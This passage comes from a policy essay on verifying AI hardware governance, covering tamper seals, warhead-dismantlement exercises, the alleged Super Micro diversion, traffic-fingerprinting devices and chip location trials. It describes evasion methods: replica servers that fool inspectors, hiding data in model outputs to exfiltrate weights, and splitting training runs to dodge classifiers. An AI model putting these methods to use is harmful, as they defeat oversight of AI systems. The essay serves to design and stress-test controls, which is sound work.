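This is discouraging for plans to seal AI servers, since a state would have far more people, tools and time. The figures date from 2008 or earlier, and an enclosure built around a server may do better than a seal on a container door. But its makers would have to show that it does, and a high price or advanced electronics would not be enough evidence.

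The team also found simple, inexpensive fixes for 60% of the attacks, and feasible but harder or costlier ones for another 27%. The simple fixes sometimes involved a small change to the seal, but more often a change in how people install and inspect it. Testing a prototype seal without its inspectors would therefore miss much of what determines whether the seal works.

Johnston (2005) argues in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* that the purpose of an assessment is to improve a seal, not to certify it, and that an assessment that finds no weaknesses is worthless and should be repeated. That seems too strong as a general rule, because a skilled team's failure to find weaknesses is some evidence of security. It makes more sense for seals, because his team had defeated every seal it studied.

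Two of his complaints apply directly to AI chips. Makers usually asked for an assessment when a seal was in or near production, which was too late to change the design. Sponsors also rarely paid for the last four of his twelve steps, which are to perfect the attacks, demonstrate them, test them rigorously and test the fixes. These steps are expensive and make security managers uncomfortable, but they are also where a regulator is most likely to learn what an attack costs and whether a fix works.

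### A mock weapons inspection

In 2007, Britain and Norway began studying how inspectors could confirm that a country had dismantled a nuclear warhead without learning secrets about its design. The problem resembles double-blind testing of an AI model, because the host has to prove something about an object it can't fully show.

*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes an exercise held in Norway in June 2009. The two countries swapped roles. Norwegians played hosts from Torland, a fictional nuclear-armed country, and Britons played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. Torland had ten bombs and had invited Luvania to watch it dismantle one. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium, so no real weapon secrets were at risk.

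The hosts searched and escorted the inspectors, covered sensitive objects and reviewed every page of notes. They also supplied and operated the measuring equipment for the high-security area. To check a sealed container, the hosts used a jointly designed device called an information barrier. It checked whether the radiation from the container matched the declared material, showed only a green or red light, and deleted the measurements. The hosts supplied the seals too, so the inspectors added glitter set in glue, photographed the random pattern, and compared it with later photographs to check that nobody had swapped a seal.

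The inspectors reported high confidence that they had followed the declared object through the whole process, but they couldn't confirm that it was a bomb of the declared type. If Torland had started by handing over a fake that emitted the right radiation, the inspectors would have tracked the fake. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the initialization problem. AI evaluators face a version of it, because an enclave can prove which weights it tested but not that customers use the same ones.

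Their confidence is also hard to interpret. Some seals peeled off painted walls, and the inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal. The teams noticed several points where the hosts could have diverted material. The secrecy rules had gaps too, because the inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised.

A second exercise, in December 2010, had a less helpful host. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012) describes an inspection by Norwegians of a low-security building at a real British nuclear weapons site, with British staff playing Torland. The planners told the hosts to put security first and to react to requests instead of offering information. The hosts refused to provide maps and allowed only four inspectors at a time, for 75 minutes. The inspectors met the visit's formal objectives, but with low confidence, and couldn't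 identify the routes by which someone might remove material.

The inspectors' confidence therefore depended heavily on how cooperative the hosts were. Neither account describes a host team with secret orders to cheat, so the exercises don't show whether confident inspectors were right more often than doubtful ones. A country that was cheating could be as friendly as Torland was in 2009. In a separate exercise that the United States and Britain sponsored in 2010 and 2011, participants' confidence was easy to disrupt, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. A better test would include hidden cheating, so that the organisers could compare what the inspectors believed with what the hosts had done.

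The exercises improved the design. In 2010, the inspectors picked seals at random from the hosts' supply, took one set away to dismantle, and had the hosts use another set. If a host had doctored a fifth of its seals, inspectors who dismantled ten would have about an 89% chance of getting at least one doctored seal. The same method could work for servers or network equipment that one side supplies and the other has to trust. The chosen items need careful handling, though, because both teams in the exercise lost sight of the chosen seals at times before the hosts attached them.

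The information barrier took longer. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the developers adapted it to real plutonium and tested it at a Scottish nuclear site in 2012. They then improved its accuracy and tested it again on standard samples in 2014, partly to estimate its error rate in a laboratory. Seven years into the project, they were still working out how to interpret a result from an unknown object in the field.

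### The Super Micro case

Smugglers may find it easier to fool an inspector than to defeat a device. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, which builds AI servers, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. The three were co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and contractor Ting-Wei Sun (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026).

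According to the indictment, the servers were supposed to be in storage but had already gone to China. In December 2025, Sun allegedly helped stage dummy servers and made false statements to a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect. Avellar and Grunewald add that the dummies were non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the group allegedly used a hair dryer to attach the serial numbers.

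Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Constantin reported in October that Chang had not appeared in court. Sun's plea supports the claim of a conspiracy, but the details about the replicas come from the indictment and remain allegations. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

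If the allegations are true, the evaders protected a scheme worth billions with stickers and a false identity, without having to extract a key. This matters for the Chip Security Act, which accepts audits in place of location checks, because an auditor who only reads labels could miss that a whole warehouse of chips had been diverted.

A location check alone wouldn't have solved the problem either, because it can't reach servers in storage. Combining the two would help. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm that the equipment works. They also suggest asking a powered-on chip for cryptographic attestation, as a stronger check than its serial number. A replica could not pass that test. An evader would then have to keep some genuine chips on site and hope that the inspector chose those, so the inspector should choose at random.

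The case came to court, so we may learn little from it about more careful smugglers. But prosecutors charged people who worked for or with the manufacturer, which suggests that a red team should include such people. They know the labels and paperwork well, and a team of outside hackers might not think of those.

### A device that records a data centre's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, April 2026) proposes a device meant to stop a data centre's operator from running a secret AI workload and sending out the results. A red team could measure the device's security quite directly.

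1. All traffic between the data centre and the outside world passes through the device.
2. The device rewrites the parts of each message's header where the operator could hide a signal, and sends messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing gives little away. If a rewritten part has to be random, the operator and the verifier generate the number together, so neither can choose it.
3. The device hashes the contents and sends the verifier only the hashes.
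4. Optical splitters copy the signals inside the device to both sides, so each can check the other's components and neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied.
5. The verifier later picks some of the hashes. The operator sends the matching data to a separate secure cluster, which repeats the work and checks that the results agree.

So far the device exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical data centre link is about 2,600 times faster, but other researchers have built equipment that cleans traffic at such speeds. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost roughly a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a smaller sum for parts. The demonstration could need only one AI server, the device and one server for checking.

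The main known weakness is that an operator could hide messages in the AI model's answers, because checkers have to tolerate small differences when they repeat a calculation, as in proof-of-learning. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is busy and the operator controls every answer. The researchers expect the leak to shrink as developers make AI calculations exactly repeatable.

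They also call for specialists in cybersecurity and physical security to attack the design. A demonstration could include such attacks from the start, with one team trying to get a file out through the device while another watches for it. This would give a leak rate to compare with the estimate. Gargiulo and Kulp tested their power-supply detector in a similar way. A test on one server would provide much less evidence about whether the device is the only way for data to leave a real building. The design assumes that someone else is watching for hidden radio links and signals sent through the power lines.

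### A fleet trial for chip location

A trial of location checks on a few thousand chips could include a red team. It could also include hidden cheating, which the UK-Norway exercises lacked. The numbers below are only examples.

| Part of the trial | What it measures | Example pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 chips that stay where their owners say | False alarms | At most 1% flagged in any month |
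| 60 chips that the organisers move in secret | Share of moves detected, and how quickly | At least 54 flagged within 30 days |
| 20 chips in the hands of a red team | Cost of evasion | At least $10,000 for each further chip once the method works |
| Investigation of every alert | Whether people reach the right conclusion | At least 90% correct |

When testing for false alarms on chips that stay put, the number of sites matters more than the number of chips, because chips at one site tend to fail together. If the trial covered 60 sites and none had a false alarm, the true share of sites with false alarms could still be about 5%. With 300 sites, that limit falls to 1%, so a regulator would learn more from ten chips at each of 300 sites than from 50 at each of 60. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already covers far more than 3,000 chips, so recruiting sites shouldn't be the main obstacle.

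The organisers also need to know where these chips really are. They could ask owners to send in randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours, an idea from Avellar and Grunewald.

**Chips that move.** The staff who run the checks would know that some chips will move, but not which ones or when. A check with a true detection rate of 95% would have a 97% chance of meeting the pass mark, while one with a rate of 80% would have a 3% chance. Some of the moved chips should stop communicating, as smuggled ones might, to test whether anyone notices. At a few sites, the organisers could also leave replicas in place of the moved chips to test the inspectors.

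Chips going silent suggests cheating only if chips rarely go silent for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would lose about 450 chips a year to ordinary faults, so 2,000 chips going silent would stand out, but 50 probably would not.

The organisers can't send restricted chips to China for a test, so they need a stand-in, as the warhead exercise used cobalt. They could treat South Korea as forbidden territory for chips registered in Japan. But Chinese networks have different routes and delays, so the organisers should also time signals to ordinary rented computers in China.

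The red team's task would be to make chips in the forbidden territory pass as chips at their registered sites. It might get $1 million, full technical documents and permission to ruin some of the chips. At least one member should have inside knowledge of the manufacturer. The team should get ten chips past the check, not just one, and record the time and money spent on each. The pass mark excludes the cost of developing the method, because a large smuggler could spread that over thousands of chips. At the Action Fund's prices, $10,000 would add at least 20% to the cost of a smuggled chip. Before seeing the results, the Commerce Department should decide whether that is enough to deter smugglers.

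The red team will probably find a flaw on its first attempt, and Johnston's experience with seals suggests that some of the fixes will be cheap. Two rounds would therefore be fairer. One team would attack for three months, the engineers would have three months to make repairs, and a different team would then attack for another three. Only the second round would count towards the pass mark. The trial would take about nine months, within the Chip Security Act's one-year deadline. The organisers should secure money for the second round before the first begins, because sponsors tend to lose interest once the first is over.

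## What must hold for a prototype's result to carry over to deployment

Even a nine-month trial with hidden moves and a red team would differ from enforcing the law. South Korea would stand in for China, and the organisers would pay people to evade the check and explain how they did it. To rely on the result, officials would have to judge that such differences don't matter much. Sociologists and philosophers have studied such judgements in fields from missiles to schools, and their work helps identify which questions a prototype doesn't answer.

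### Test conditions and real use

The sociologist Trevor Pinch argued in 1993 that people can learn about real use from a test only if they judge the two to be alike. No two situations are alike in every way, so extending a result to a wider setting means assuming that some differences don't matter, and others can always challenge that assumption. Pinch, Malcolm Ashmore and Michael Mulkay make the same point in *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (edited by Bijker and Law, 1992).

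Donald MacKenzie, another sociologist, found such a challenge in the history of US nuclear missiles. The military tested their accuracy by firing them from California towards the Marshall Islands in the Pacific. Supporters of crewed bombers argued that successful tests there didn't show that missiles would work in a nuclear war. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but missiles aimed at the Soviet Union would indeed have flown a different route, over the Arctic. According to Marres and Stark's *Put to the Test* (2020), MacKenzie concluded that logic and physical facts alone don't settle such arguments. People accept most test results because the relevant experts agree on what counts as an adequate test. Experts don't yet agree on this for location checks on AI chips, which helps explain why advocates and trade associations draw opposite conclusions from the same prototype.

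In 1988, Harry Collins distinguished experiments from public displays. Experimenters don't yet know the result, whereas people who stage a display are already confident of it and want to convince an audience. One of his cases was a crash that Britain's electricity board staged on live television in July 1984, in which a train travelling at 100 miles an hour hit a flask built to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask stayed intact and lost very little pressure, according to IFLScience, which adds that conventional tests could have shown most of this. But the public had not wanted to take the experts' word for it. Their attitude was "we want to see you actually do it", as one organiser put it in a quotation from Collins and Pinch's *Crash!* (2009).

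The crash was also an experiment. Engineers had fitted instruments to the flask so they could measure, rather than assume, how closely the standard laboratory impact tests matched a realistic severe accident. The H100 location prototype could also have been both a display and an experiment, but without published timings, the public can use it only as a display.

In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), the philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie argue that a policy's result in one place carries over to another only if the policy works by the same process in both, and the new place has the other things that process needs, which they call support factors. California cut class sizes in the 1990s after a successful trial in Tennessee, but it didn't have enough qualified teachers and classrooms, and the results were disappointing.

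This makes Pinch's problem more manageable, because the test site and the deployment site need to be alike only in the ways that affect the result. Signals can't travel faster than light anywhere, so a location check works by the same process in Malaysia and Virginia. The check also needs nearby landmarks, a key that nobody has copied, and staff who follow up on failures. Any of these could be missing.

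Marres and Stark add that many tests now take place in society and change the setting they are meant to study. They recommend studying a test's effects as well as its result. Nvidia's tracking requirement for foreign neoclouds may change how smugglers operate. If they respond by buying chips through other kinds of companies, the early results will be weak evidence of how well the system can catch smugglers a year later.

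### Seven bridging assumptions

These ideas suggest asking which conditions of real use a prototype included. For the mechanisms here, anyone who argues from a prototype to deployment usually has to assume seven things:

- The hardware is the same. A result on one H100 is good evidence about other H100s with the same firmware, and weaker evidence about a B200 or another company's chip.
- The assets are real. Organisations are more careful, and sometimes more secretive, when they could lose a valuable model or a shipment of chips.
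- The scale is comparable. Rare faults and odd configurations appear only in large fleets.
- The operators are not the builders. Builders know which warnings to ignore and can repair a failed run by hand, but a customer's technician may not.
- The error rates are tolerable, given how many people are available to investigate alerts.
- The system has faced an adversary with resources like those of a real cheat.
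- Somebody has a reason to keep the system running after the demonstration ends, including when it annoys paying customers.

The list helps find the assumptions that a particular proposal depends on, and a prototype shouldn't be faulted for leaving out conditions that its intended use won't include. For example, a voluntary evaluation between organisations that trust each other doesn't need a strong test against cheating, and a treaty between ten data centres doesn't need evidence from a million chips.

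### How the cases compare

The table shows which assumptions people have publicly tested for each system's own purpose, so the marks for phones concern protecting apps, not controlling exports. An assumption is marked "tested" even if the system failed the test, and "untested" if there seems to be no public result.

| Case | Same hardware | Real assets | Scale | Outside operators | Error rates | Adversary | Incentives |
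|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 location prototype | Partly | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Partly | Tested | Partly | Partly | Untested | Untested | Partly |
| GPU fingerprint | Partly | Untested | Untested | Untested | Partly | Untested | Untested |
| Gemini evaluations | Partly | Tested | Untested | Partly | Untested | Untested | Untested |
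| Proof-of-learning | Partly | Untested | Untested | Partly | Partly | Tested | Untested |
| Training certificates from a CPU enclave | Partly | Untested | Untested | Untested | Partly | Partly | Untested |
| Phone attestation | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Partly | Tested | Tested |
| Game consoles | Tested | Tested | Tested | Partly | Untested | Tested | Tested |
| Anti-cheat software | Tested | Tested | Tested | Partly | Partly | Tested | Tested |

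Some of these marks are debatable. Fleet Intelligence gets "partly" for scale because it covers only part of the fleet that a law would cover. The GPU fingerprint gets "partly" for error rates based on results from 24 chips.

The AI mechanisms with the most political attention are not the ones that have had the most adversarial testing. Researchers have attacked proof-of-learning more than any other prototype in the table, yet its first tests used only small image classifiers and no law depends on it. The location prototype is part of a current debate in Congress, but its row in the table has the fewest entries. The difference probably has more to do with publication than with difficulty, because proof-of-learning's published description was complete and other people could use it to try to break the mechanism.

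The three deployed systems have the fullest rows, but their marks do not automatically apply to AI chips. Phones use different hardware, so anyone who cites them as evidence has to recheck the assumptions, starting with the first.

Combining rows, such as real assets from the Gemini evaluations with an adversary from proof-of-learning, would also be a mistake because the conditions affect one another. Real secrets made the Gemini evaluations harder to check than the 2024 pilot, and the variety of players' PCs led EA to make the exemption that *Battlefield 6* cheats used. A trial that adds one condition at a time can miss such problems.

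Incentives are easy to overlook because a prototype's makers already have their own reasons to make it work. Iden Wickings, who ran budgeting trials in Britain's National Health Service, first gave hospital doctors budgets and saw some change. He then tried giving them only the cost figures. In an interview for the chapter in Bijker and Law's collection, he said everybody called the information valuable, but he "saw nothing for three years". A location check could likewise have no effect if it reports to officials who have no duty to act.

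### How prototypes become ratings

Lawmakers seldom read the papers that describe prototypes. They are more likely to read a review, which may leave out the papers' qualifications. In 1979, Wickings began a trial of doctors' budgets in three health districts. A government inquiry in 1983 recommended such budgets more widely, and Pinch, Ashmore and Mulkay write that the inquiry seems to have relied largely on his research. Wickings was uneasy about the word "experimenting". He said his team had been gradually learning the conditions under which the method was likely to succeed, a much more modest claim than saying the method was ready for use nationwide.

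Ansari's April 2026 review rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale adapted from technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that NASA developed. The top tier, "currently deployable", corresponds to levels 7 to 9 and is defined as "functional prototypes or production systems exist". This puts a laboratory demonstration in the same tier as a widely used product. On NASA's scale, a prototype reaches level 7 only if it works in the environment where people will use it. Ansari's short definition leaves out the environment, which matters most for whether a prototype's result carries over to deployment.

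Fortunately, Ansari's ratings of location checks and enclaves on AI chips reflect the task as well as the existence of a device. Applied literally, the definition would make location checks currently deployable because of the H100 prototype, but Ansari rates the software version near-term and says that a version with strong tamper resistance requires R&D. Ansari also rates enclaves on AI chips "requires R&D" for governance, even though Nvidia already sells them for commercial use.

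Other ratings are more generous. Ansari calls power monitoring currently deployable for coarse detection of AI training, but notes that no published study measures how often it gives false alarms. Physical inspection is also in the top tier, because inspectors can visit data centres without new technology. However, the dummy servers in the Super Micro indictment suggest that a visit may not expose a determined cheat.

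### Workload classification

The gap between cooperative and adversarial tests is clearest for workload classification, working out what kind of job a group of chips is doing. A cloud company can measure power use, network traffic, processor activity and memory traffic. A program trained on past jobs then uses these measurements to recognise AI training. According to Ansari, such programs have identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures.

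Even with honest customers, that accuracy could produce many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a company's 10,000 jobs are large training runs, and that the program classifies 95% of each kind of job correctly. It would flag 95 of the training runs and 495 of the other jobs, so only about one alert in six would be correct. That may be good enough for choosing which customers to ask for more information, but not for cutting anyone off.

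A customer could try to hide a training run in several ways. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which a developer could split the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, into 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. Spreading the work across several cloud companies would make the pattern harder to see, because no single company would have all the measurements. Training can also involve long gaps between bursts of communication, as with INTELLECT-1, a model whose training computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

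Ansari found no systematic test of deliberate evasion, and therefore rated workload classification "currently deployable" where customers cooperate and "near-term" where they may cheat. Splitting the rating was right, but "near-term" still seems too confident. On Ansari's scale, it means that the remaining work requires engineering but no fundamental research, and nobody can know that until people have tried hard to fool the classifiers. Gargiulo and Kulp's attempts to disguise training on an H200 are a promising start, but they covered only one chip, and the extra detection rule was aimed at a disguise the researchers already knew.

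Later in the April review, Ansari lists workload classification among the "currently deployable" mechanisms with which domestic regulation can function, without repeating that customers have to cooperate. The same list includes identity checks on cloud customers, which Ansari had earlier rated near-term. A legislator who read only the closing discussion would think both were ready.

### Asking "deployable against whom?"

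*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) applies a similar method to 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use, such as filtering a model's answers or limiting how many requests a customer can send. Ansari describes the scale as identical to the one from April, but the top tier now requires that a major provider already use the underlying technology in production, so a prototype is no longer enough. The rating covers only whether that technology is available. Ansari uses a separate grid to assess each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of resources with four roles: the model's developer, the company or state that runs it, its users, and anyone who retrains it.

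In the grid, 15 of the 20 mechanisms are currently deployable. Thirteen are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three are adequate against a user with the most resources, and none against a state that runs the model itself. Under a treaty, that state is the party whose compliance is in question. Quoting only the number of deployable mechanisms would therefore mislead a treaty negotiator, just as quoting only the result for states would mislead a company worried about teenagers misusing its chatbot.

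This review also covers workload classification, but the term means something different here. Many large models contain components called experts and use only a few of them for each request. Ansari proposes logging which experts each request uses, to infer what people are using the model for. The rating is near-term because no surveyed provider offers such logs to customers. The two reviews therefore don't show workload classification moving from one tier to another.

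Ansari filled in the September grid by judgement and chose the lower rating when unsure. The grid has no separate mark for "untested", so "inadequate" can mean either that somebody has broken the mechanism or that nobody has tried. One rating may be too high. The grid lists enclave attestation as partly effective against a state that runs the model, but that state would own the machines and could use an attack like TEE.fail.

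A second person independently rated the readiness of seven of the mechanisms and agreed with Ansari on five. The second rater put the other two, both in Ansari's top tier, one step lower. Seven is a small sample, but checking ratings this way is good practice, and the April review didn't do it.

A product in use today may not last. Ansari counts reporting capability tests as currently deployable, citing services from several companies. One was OpenAI's Evals platform, which OpenAI had scheduled to shut down on 30 November 2026. Other providers still offer similar services, but a regulation that relied on OpenAI's platform would have needed a replacement within three months of the review.

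The September practice fits the evidence better than the other one, because nearly every case in the table looks strong or weak depending on who is trying to cheat. But people will still quote the single readiness rating. Baker and colleagues avoid this problem by listing advantages and disadvantages instead. For example, they describe whistleblower programmes as ready to implement but of unclear effectiveness, because success depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices.

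Rating specific claims instead of mechanisms would be better still. For example, "currently deployable" could become "Classifiers recognise undisguised AI training in a cloud company's data centre with 95% accuracy, and nobody has systematically tested them against disguise". This is longer, but lawmakers can see from it what the evidence supports, and funders can see which test to pay for next.

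### The case for building prototypes anyway

Prototypes are still worth building because they expose problems that designers would probably not find on paper. Pour Demain's test on GLM-5.1 showed that a tool for looking inside a model made the overhead of confidential computing about five times as large. The Gemini evaluations showed that Google's own versions of some functions would be hard to replace with code that outsiders could check. Neither problem is fatal, and the next team can plan for both.

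A prototype can also refute the claim that something is technically impossible. The H100 demonstration showed that a chip can answer a timed challenge. The fact that a small team needed only a few weeks also narrows the range of plausible development costs, although it is little help in estimating the cost of running the system for years. These results were informative for officials who had heard only "infeasible" from industry and "easy" from advocates.

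The most valuable result of a prototype may be that other people can attack it, as they did with proof-of-learning. A private demonstration like the H100 one doesn't have this benefit. Valuing a prototype for the attacks it prompts is an example of what Marres and Stark mean by judging a test by what it leads to.

A successful demonstration risks making further tests seem unnecessary. After the train crash, the electricity board's organiser said the public "ought to be" convinced, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund already describes location verification as proven. A failed demonstration can have the same effect. In December 1984, US agencies crashed a remotely piloted airliner to show that a fuel additive would prevent a fireball. The plane came down off its planned line, a steel cutter sliced into an engine, and the plane caught fire. The additive never came into general use, although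 the crash was not the test its designers had planned.

The benefits of prototypes seem to outweigh the risks, provided that officials can easily reverse their decisions. If the Commerce Department adopts signal timing too early as one source of leads among several, it can drop the method a year later, having lost some money and time. But if it approves large chip exports because it trusts the method, it can't recall the chips. Prototype makers can reduce the risk with very little effort by publishing a list of the conditions they didn't test alongside the result.
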